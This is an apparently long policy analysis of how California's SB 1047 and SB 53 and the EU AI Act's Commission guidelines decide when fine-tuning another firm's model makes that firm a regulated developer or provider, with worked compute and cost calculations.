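The floor did not ease the concern that open models might disappear, because it left the original developer responsible for what smaller firms made. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reports on a letter, signed by more than 100 startups, in which Y Combinator argued that people who misuse language models should be held responsible, not the developers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill favored the largest companies' models and derivatives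 built on them, and would discourage anyone from training a rival.

### Why $7 million was not close to the threshold

The $7 million average for 2023 is close to the bill's $10 million, and the enterprises' plans for 2024 would have taken it past that amount. A reader might at first conclude that SB 1047 would have covered ordinary corporate users of AI.

But the $7 million was a large enterprise's combined spending on APIs, self-hosting and fine-tuning, and only about $2 million of it may have gone to training. The bill's $10 million threshold applied to the market price of the computation used to fine-tune one model.

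Even a firm that spent $10 million on a single fine-tuning job would have been well below the compute threshold. On H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the amounts are as follows:

| Spent on one fine-tuning job | Operations at $2 per chip-hour | Share of 3 × 10^25 | Operations at $2.95 per chip-hour | Share of 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 5.0 × 10^24 | 17% | 3.4 × 10^24 | 11% |
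| $10 million | 7.1 × 10^24 | 24% | 4.8 × 10^24 | 16% |
| $35 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | 83% | 1.7 × 10^25 | 56% |

The last row is five times the 2023 average, the top of the range that the enterprises planned for 2024. A company that spent all of it on fine-tuning one model would still have fallen short of 3 × 10^25 operations. That much compute takes about 21 million chip-hours, or almost two and a half years on 1,000 H100s, and is about three times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

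A lower cost estimate doesn't change the result. Mowshowitz cited a rough calculation from early 2024 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At that rate, reaching the fine-tuning threshold would have cost $21 million, more than twice the bill's $10 million condition. That condition would matter only if H100s, at the same efficiency, rented for less than about 47 cents an hour.

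Under the thresholds the legislature chose, the cost condition for a new model starts to decide coverage once a dollar buys more than 10^18 operations, because $100 million then buys more than 10^26. For a fine-tuned model, a dollar has to buy more than 3 × 10^18. The price of computing would therefore have had to fall to a third of the level at which the $100 million condition starts to matter before the $10 million condition had any effect.

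The $10 million cost condition would have mattered sooner if the Government Operations Agency had lowered the compute threshold. If the agency had reduced it to 10^24 operations, which cost about $2 million at $2.95 an hour, a firm would still have had no duties until it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, or about 4.8 × 10^24 operations. The condition worked mainly as a limit on the regulator, as Calvin had described it.

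### Who was responsible below the threshold

A firm that fine-tuned a covered model without crossing the threshold would have had no developer duties under the bill, though other laws would still have applied to it. Responsibility stayed with the original developer, which had to take reasonable care, before releasing a model, that neither the model nor any "covered model derivative" would cause a critical harm. Its safety protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with changes that others might make.

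That responsibility had limits. The developer only had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and only had to report incidents involving those copies or the covered model itself. If someone else used a modified copy to cause harm, the developer was responsible only if its own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin gave the example of a malicious user who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, in which case the original model would not have materially enabled the harm.

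Mowshowitz had supported dividing responsibility in roughly this way. He argued that another firm should be responsible for the resulting model if it does most of the training, but that the original developer should remain responsible if the other firm does only a little. The problem, which the committee had noticed, is that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and a developer that has published the model's weights cannot stop anyone from doing it.

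### An odd definition of small fine-tunes

The final definition of a derivative does not quite fit this division. It includes a copy of a covered model that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost that the developer reasonably assesses to be more than $10 million. Read literally, the cost condition applies to small fine-tunes as well as large ones. A copy that a firm fine-tuned for $50,000 therefore falls outside this clause, and it used too little compute to be a new covered model.

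| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Literal result | Probable intention |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 × 10^25 operations, over $10 million | New covered model | New covered model |
| Under 3 × 10^25 operations, over $10 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| Under 3 × 10^25 operations, $10 million or less | Neither | Derivative |
| At least 3 × 10^25 operations, $10 million or less | Neither | Derivative |

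Almost every real fine-tuning job would have fallen in the third row, so a literal reading leaves out the cases the legislature created the category to cover.

The official enrolled bill contains these words, so they are not a copying error. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), a comparison of the last two versions, shows the same phrase on 22 August, and AGORA's database entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), matches it. In July the clause had no cost condition, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described it then as covering copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The drafters most likely added the $10 million condition to the definition of a covered model in August and repeated it in the definition of a derivative without reversing it. If they had reversed it, a derivative would have been a copy fine-tuned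 with less than 3 × 10^25 operations or for $10 million or less.

Commentators did not read the clause literally. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* treated fine-tunes below either threshold as the original developer's responsibility. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, described derivatives as copies fine-tuned with *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations. That description reverses the bill's text and would have made derivatives the same as new covered models.

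A court would have had good reasons to fill the gap. The bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. Another clause counted any copy "combined with other software" as a derivative, which describes most fine-tuned models once a firm builds them into a product. The original developer would also have had to guard against unsafe "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning whatever it cost. A harm from a cheaply modified copy could still have counted as one that the original covered model had materially enabled. The gap in the text would have mattered most for fine-tuned weights published without other software, but even then the original developer could not have relied on it.

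The error only made it unclear how far the original developer's responsibility extended. It would not have created duties for small firms, because a firm that spent $50,000 on fine-tuning was not a developer on either reading.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that the main question in the debate was whether a law should select AI models by their cost and the number of computations used to develop them, or by a system's actual risks. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them.

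His point about specialised models applies especially to the fine-tuning test. Firms fine-tune mainly to specialise a model, and the bill did not cover the result unless the base model was among the largest in the world. But the high thresholds also kept startups out of the bill. A law that covered small specialised models would need another way to exempt thousands of harmless ones, and risk is much harder to measure in advance than compute or cost.

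Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Newsom had objected to compute as a criterion, but a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower successor that again starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations.

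## The EU's one-third rule for firms that modify models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. Under the Act, a model that another firm has fine-tuned can count as a new model, but the Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning that takes. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 propose that a firm that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

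The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on these models, and it intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The two thresholds for models

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since that is hard to test, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a 2025 count by Epoch AI of at least 201 models above this threshold.

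The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. A model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it handles an unusually wide range of tasks. A firm whose fine-tuning left a model able to do only one narrow task should therefore fall outside these rules, however much compute it used.

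The Act itself sets the second threshold, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold matches or exceeds the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It may argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold this classification if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

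### When a modifier becomes a provider

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission took this idea from general EU product rules, under which a product overhauled to change its performance or purpose may count as new. An indicator of significant change, according to the Commission, is that the modifier's own training compute exceeds a third of the original model's.

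The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. Firms that modify large models would reach a fixed threshold with far less data than firms that modify small ones.

For full supervised fine-tuning, the rule amounts to comparing token counts. A firm exceeds the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, counting every pass through the data.

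The rule applies only if the firm also places the modified model on the EU market, wherever the firm is based. It can do this by publishing the weights, selling access through an API or building the model into an app. Internal use counts too if it is essential to a product or service for other people, or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

It is less clear who has modified a model when a firm fine-tunes it through the original developer's API. The Commission will decide such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers never hold the weights, so OpenAI might count as the modifier of its own model.

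### An example with an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

original compute ≈ 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

one third of that = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The base model is general-purpose under the Commission's guide and well below the threshold for systemic risk. Another firm would normally become a provider if it used more than 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to modify the model. Full fine-tuning would take more than 5 trillion tokens to pass that amount. The chip time would cost about $340,000 at $2 an hour, but very few companies have that much text.

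To reach the threshold, a firm would have to repeat the earlier job for a model of this size (three passes over 100 million tokens) nearly 17,000 times. With an adapter, it would have to train on 7.5 trillion tokens. With reinforcement learning, the model would have to generate 3 trillion tokens, or 300 million answers of 10,000 tokens each.

### When the original compute is unknown

A firm can apply the one-third rule only if it knows roughly how much compute was used to train its base model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can find its parameter count, but the developer may not have published the number of training tokens. The Commission therefore provides a fallback threshold for modifiers that cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the base model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other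 general-purpose model.

The fallback can be far from the true line:

| Base model | Original compute | One third of it | Fallback line | How much lower the fallback is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 7 times |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 63 times |
| Just below the systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 100 times |
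| A model with systemic risk | 4 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 times |
| One of the largest models | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 times |

The fallback is nearly always stricter because it is calculated as if the base model had only just reached the threshold for its class. If a firm trains the 8-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens, it uses 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is only 7 per cent of the original compute, so the firm isn't a provider under the one-third rule. If the firm could not know or estimate the original compute, the same training would exceed the fallback threshold. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 79 billion tokens would be enough to reach that threshold, using about half a per cent of the developer's original compute.

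The fallback threshold also rises a hundredfold when the base model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A firm that does not know the original compute can therefore do much more training on a model with systemic risk than on a slightly smaller one before it becomes a provider, although its duties are heavier once it becomes one.

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that the one-third rule is hard to apply when the original compute is unknown. But a rough estimate may be enough, because the Commission accepts a 30 per cent margin of error. If a firm could show that the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model had used between 10.5 trillion and 19.5 trillion tokens, the firm could estimate 15 trillion and stay within the margin. It would then use the ordinary one-third rule, which is much more lenient for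 most base models.

### What the Commission counts as training compute

Companies may estimate their compute by any method as long as they believe the result is within a 30 per cent margin of error. They can use either of the two usual methods, which are a formula based on parameters and tokens and a calculation from chip use. They must record their method, their assumptions and how uncertain the result is.

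Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. A firm that trains in 8-bit format to save money gets no discount on its total.

The computation that a company has to count as training compute depends on the model's class. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the company counts only the computation that contributes directly to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, or when checking whether a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, the Commission wants the company to add up nearly all the computation that improved the model's abilities.

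| Included in the cumulative total | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training the teacher model used in distillation |
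| | Training separate reward models |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The narrower definition leaves some doubt about how much of the compute used in reinforcement learning counts. Reinforcement learning takes roughly ten operations per parameter per token, and only six of them belong to the training step. If the others do not count as contributing directly to weight updates, a firm's total is 40 per cent lower. The model in the earlier example would then have to generate 5 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion before the firm reached the threshold.

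Even under the broader definition, the rules can leave out most of the compute behind a distilled model. Suppose a teacher with 37 billion active parameters generates 4.3 billion tokens of private training examples, about as many as DeepSeek used in the supervised stage of R1. Generating them takes about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which counts towards the student's cumulative total. The teacher's pretraining does not count, though it could take ten thousand times as much compute, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.

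### What a modifier has to do

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information about the model to companies that build on it. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Those outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

A modifier that becomes a provider of an ordinary general-purpose model takes on these duties only for its own modification. Its documentation has to cover only the changes it made, and its copyright policy and data summary only the data it used. If it publishes the modified model under a free and open-source licence and doesn't charge for it, it can also avoid the documentation duties and having to appoint a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary.

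If the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier's duties are much heavier. The modifier must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattacks. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

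The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a modifier's duties as documenting the changes and the new training data. It does not mention the additional duties for models with systemic risk, so it can make a modifier's obligations seem lighter than they are.

### The original developer's own fine-tuning

The one-third rule does not apply to the company that made the base model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run and to include all later work on the model by the provider, or by another company on its behalf, including fine-tuning after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers often distil, compress and merge their models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

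On this reading, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one model because they share a pretraining run. A developer that releases a new version from the same run has to update its documentation but does not have to start again as the provider of a new model. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life.

The developer's own fine-tuning counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 10 per cent in post-training. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. An outside firm that did the same post-training on the finished model would use well below a third of the original compute, so it would normally have no provider duties.

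### The stricter proposals of April 2025

The Commission's first plan would have covered many more firms. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for such models, a tenth of the final figure. A firm that modified a model would have become a provider at a third of that threshold, roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the size of the base model.

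That was a fairly low line. A firm would have reached it by running the earlier 70-billion-parameter job about eight times, for less than $5,000 in chip time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the final rule allows about 70 times as much compute as the draft did. The consultation document set the draft's line at a third of the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, describes the draft as already using a third of the original model's compute, which makes the change look much smaller than it was.

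The Commission says it raised the general-purpose threshold because some of its original reference models were university and non-profit research projects, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover. That change alone would have raised the threshold for modifiers tenfold. Setting the modifiers' threshold relative to the base model's compute raised it further for nearly every model.

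The AI Office had also proposed treating a developer's own fine-tuning as a new model if it passed the same fixed thresholds. It was stricter about estimates too, accepting approximations without question only if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent.

For base models with systemic risk, the April threshold was roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the final guidelines keep only as the fallback. The AI Office wrote in April that a firm whose modification exceeded this threshold would have to do a new risk assessment of the whole modified model. The final guidelines do not repeat that statement, but the passage that limits a firm's duties to its modification covers only ordinary models.

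Another April rule covered modifications that take a smaller model over the systemic-risk threshold. The modifier would have had the duties for systemic risk if its compute and the original model's compute totaled more than 10^25 FLOP, and if it knew or should have known the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed those risks, because the original model was below the threshold.

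The final guidelines contain no separate rule of this kind, which may leave a gap. Suppose a firm adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the firm has added only 22 per cent of the original compute, so the indicator doesn't make it a provider. The original developer isn't responsible for the extra training either. This can happen only when the base model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding less than a third to a smaller model cannot bring the total above 10^25. The gap probably doesn't exist for firms that add more than a third, since a firm that becomes a provider has to include the compute used to produce the original weights in its cumulative total.

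### Small modifications with large effects

The Commission expects few modifiers to qualify as providers for now. It calls the rule primarily forward-looking, and its FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The published fine-tuning projects described earlier support this expectation, since they used well under 1 per cent of the compute needed to pretrain a model of the same kind.

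The rule may miss some firms that change a model significantly. The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to have that effect, which is plausible, but it cites no experiment showing that smaller modifications do not. DeepSeek roughly doubled V3's score in a mathematics competition using 5.5 per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining. The California committee that reviewed SB 1047 was troubled by OpenAI's advice that 50 to 100 examples could start to change a model's behaviour. That advice is a bigger problem for a rule based on compute than DeepSeek's result.

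In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg describe failures that could result from ordinary fine-tuning. In one hypothetical case, a firm's training data happens to contain several news reports about misconduct at the same organisation, and the fine-tuned model falsely accuses someone who works there. In another, the people training a model overlook psychological warning signs, and it gives harmful advice to a suicidal user. Neither failure would need much compute. Hacker and Holweg also point out that changing a setting such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can meaningfully alter its behaviour without any training.

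The underlying test in the guidelines is still significant change, and one third is only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle decide that a smaller modification made a firm a provider. But DLA Piper criticises the guidelines for not specifying what "significant change" means, and the FAQ presents the one-third figure as the test itself. A firm well below a third therefore has good reason to think it won't be treated as a provider, but it can't be certain.

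Regulators could instead measure how much the model has changed. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines two ways to do this. One is to compare the original and modified models directly, either by their abilities across many tasks or by their answers to individual questions. The other is to use proxies such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning. The European Commission (2025) says the series of studies that includes this one informed its guidelines, but it chose a proxy, compute, for firms that modify models. A firm can calculate its compute before training but can compare the models' behaviour only afterwards.

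Hacker, a lawyer at the European University Viadrina, and Holweg, a management scholar at Oxford, propose a test that combines both kinds of evidence. They keep a compute threshold but add consequence scanning, in which a team works through a product's possible intended and unintended effects. This is meant to show whether the modification has introduced a new risk or worsened an existing one. A small fine-tune for medical advice could then receive more scrutiny than a larger one for writing birthday poems.

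To support this, they recommend an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis, in which a firm lists the ways its model could fail and ranks them by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they would be. They also want the original developer to test the base model under general conditions and the modifier to test its version in the setting where people will use it. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can run a harmful request through both versions to see whether the fault came from the modification.

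The Oxford test deals with the main weakness of the one-third rule, but it would be harder to apply because two firms that can agree on a ratio of token counts may still disagree about whether a risk has grown. The Commission wanted criteria that are simple to check because so many firms have to check them. If every firm that fine-tunes had to scan for consequences, thousands would have to do a risk assessment just to find out whether the law covered them. Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler compliance options for small and medium-sized firms, which would reduce the burden but not remove it.

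They would also use the same definition of a substantial modification in the EU's product liability law, so that a new provider would also become the "manufacturer" of the modified model and could be liable for its defects. The Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a firm that stays below one third avoids the provider's duties but could still have to pay compensation for harm its model causes.

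### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). So any company with a turnover below €500 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, which could ruin a small firm that modifies models. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

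In May 2026 the Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still carried the July 2025 text, which the Commission can revise or withdraw as technology and the market change. The EU did amend the AI Act itself in 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, says the amendment responded to practical problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

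Early enforcement has focused on original developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, but mentions no firm that became a provider by modifying someone else's model. It also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, including those about compute. A firm that modifies a model likewise works out for itself whether it has used more than a third of the original compute, and it does not have to notify anyone if it concludes that it has not.

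## US laws that add fine-tuning to a model's total compute

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that state laws later adopted. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward the total. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Unlike the order, the California and New York laws expressly count fine-tuning, but they leave it unclear whether a firm that fine-tunes another developer's model must also count the compute that developer used.

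### What counts towards 10^26 in SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Unlike SB 1047, it has no separate threshold for fine-tuned models.

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations are calculations with whole numbers, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in a whole-number format. The total includes computing power used for the first training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

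These laws are fairly clear for a company that fine-tunes its own model. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model. Under the executive order, the developer could have argued that only the pretraining counted.

SB 53 does not specify whether the compute used to generate and compare answers during reinforcement learning counts toward a model's total, whereas the European Commission's guidelines list what to include when a model may pose systemic risk.

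### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

SB 53 covers two classes of developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using enough computing power to meet the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Extra duties of a large frontier developer |
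|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish a transparency report with contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety planning | No duty | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year |
| Safety incidents | Report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and imminent dangers to life to a suitable authority within 24 hours | None |
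| Using a model internally | No duty | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Make no such claims about following its framework |
| Employees | Do not punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers or violations | Provide an anonymous way to report them inside the company |

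SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

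A developer must publish the transparency report when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to third parties. A frontier developer that uses its model only internally does not have to publish one. If it is a large frontier developer, it still needs a framework and must report on the risks of internal use.

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to large developers, those that pass both the compute and the revenue thresholds, and few models were above the compute threshold in October 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the legislature by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. They also removed all foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill,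 and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The revenue test counts all of a company's sales, including those unrelated to AI. This makes sense if a company can reach the compute threshold only by training a huge model, but much less sense if a supermarket chain can reach it by fine-tuning one.

### Whose compute counts

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Another firm downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model with 10^21 operations, which would cost about $1,400 in chip time at $2 an hour. The new version is probably still a frontier model, because its weights took more than 10^26 operations to produce. It is less clear whether the second firm is now a frontier developer.

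On one reading of SB 53, a firm that fine-tunes a model must add its own compute to the compute used to train the original model. The law counts the original training run without specifying who carried it out. It also refers to "a preceding foundation model" without saying that the model must be the developer's own. If the base model can come from anyone, the original training run probably can too.

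Under the alternative, own-compute reading, each firm counts only the operations it performed. This reading is based on the definition of a frontier developer, which requires that "the person has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold. The fine-tuning firm in the example has used a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, and someone else used the rest.

The two readings give the same result for a company that does all its own training, but not for most others:

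| Situation | Own-compute reading | Cumulative reading |
|---|---|---|
| A developer pretrains with 9.5 × 10^25 and adds 10^25 itself | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| A second firm adds 10^21 to a model of 1.2 × 10^26 | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| A second firm adds 2 × 10^25 to a model of 9 × 10^25 | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| A second firm adds 1.1 × 10^26 to a model of any size | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

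Supporters of the cumulative reading argue that anyone who builds on a model counts as having used all the compute behind it, even under the words "the person has used". Their reason is that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which could include the rule that the original run counts.

But then the words "has used" would add almost nothing, because anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically meet the condition. Courts usually try to give every part of a law some effect. The words "intends to use" would still have a purpose under the cumulative reading, since they cover a developer whose training run has not yet reached 10^26.

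Fine-tuning probably counts as "training" a frontier model under SB 53. The law describes model weights as numbers adjusted through training, and fine-tuning adjusts them. Its mention of a "preceding" model also suggests that the fine-tuned version is a new model with its own developer. But SB 53 elsewhere refers to a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which suggests that a model can change a good deal and remain the same model. If so, a firm that makes small changes may only have modified a model that someone else trained.

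When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the customer starts the job, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. SB 53 has no rule for this case, but its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so the customer might qualify under the cumulative reading.

The legislature's aims mostly support the own-compute reading. In its findings, the legislature calls for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and anticipates that models from such companies may one day require new legislation. The Assembly committee described the main targets as developers that use an extraordinarily high amount of computing power and have over $500 million in revenue. SB 53 also defines releasing a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying. The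 legislature therefore knew that other firms would modify frontier models, but it gave those firms no duties of their own, whereas SB 1047 had an explicit test for them.

The cumulative reading would also have some strange results. A startup that spent $1,400 on fine-tuning would have to publish a transparency report before offering its version to customers, though the report is short and not a great burden. Nearly any company in a16z's 2026 survey that fine-tuned a frontier model would become a large frontier developer, because all of them had revenue of at least $500 million. It would then need a public plan for managing catastrophic risks, even if it had fine-tuned the model only to answer questions about its returns policy.

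A company that fine-tunes a foundation model into a customer-service chatbot could argue that the chatbot is no longer a foundation model. SB 53 uses that term only for models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A customer-service model may not count as designed for general output. But this defence is uncertain, because fine-tuning on returns policies leaves most of the base model's general abilities in place, and anyone with the weights could adapt the model again.

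If a firm counts only the compute it used itself, a frontier model could have no frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish a report on it. In the third row of the table, the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither firm used more than 9 × 10^25. The second firm's share would cost about $28 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so this could not happen by accident.

A company might also split pretraining and reinforcement learning between two subsidiaries. SB 53 includes affiliates when it counts revenue but does not mention them when it counts compute. A court might well treat the subsidiaries as one developer, particularly if the company had split the work to avoid the law, but the cumulative reading would prevent such avoidance without a lawsuit.

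On balance, the own-compute reading better fits the law's aims and its definition of a frontier developer. The clause on later fine-tuning still has a clear purpose under that reading, because it makes developers add up the compute from all their own training. But the wording is loose enough that a large company planning to fine-tune a frontier model has reason to ask a lawyer.

### What guidance there is

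Most published summaries do not address the problem. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the total as including later fine-tuning "applied to the model", omitting the words "the developer", which are part of the difficulty. JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* both call the total cumulative. That is correct for a single developer, but neither discusses a second firm that starts from somebody else's weights, so they offer little support for either reading.

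Curl (2025), a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the law seems to require a firm to count the base model's pretraining compute. The supporting quotation, about "pre-training, fine-tuning", does not match the enacted wording, and the article does not discuss the requirement that the person has used the compute. Its conclusion about the text is therefore weaker than its account of the consequences.

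Curl's main example is Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and that model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, Airbnb could technically become a frontier developer, although developing advanced AI is not its business. Airbnb and regulators might be unable to tell whether the model passed that threshold, because Alibaba has not disclosed the figure.

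Curl also worries that, under the opposite reading, companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, could fine-tune open models and offer near-frontier abilities with little oversight. Curl proposes counting the cumulative compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl admits that someone would have to decide what "substantial" means.

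An official answer may come from California's Department of Technology, which must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and both classes of developer. Curl writes that the department can update the definition itself, but the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the legislature must adopt any change. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, but the legislature removed that power.

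SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. These criteria favour counting a firm's own compute, because the firm can estimate it in advance and its cloud provider can check it, but the firm may never learn how much compute went into its base model.

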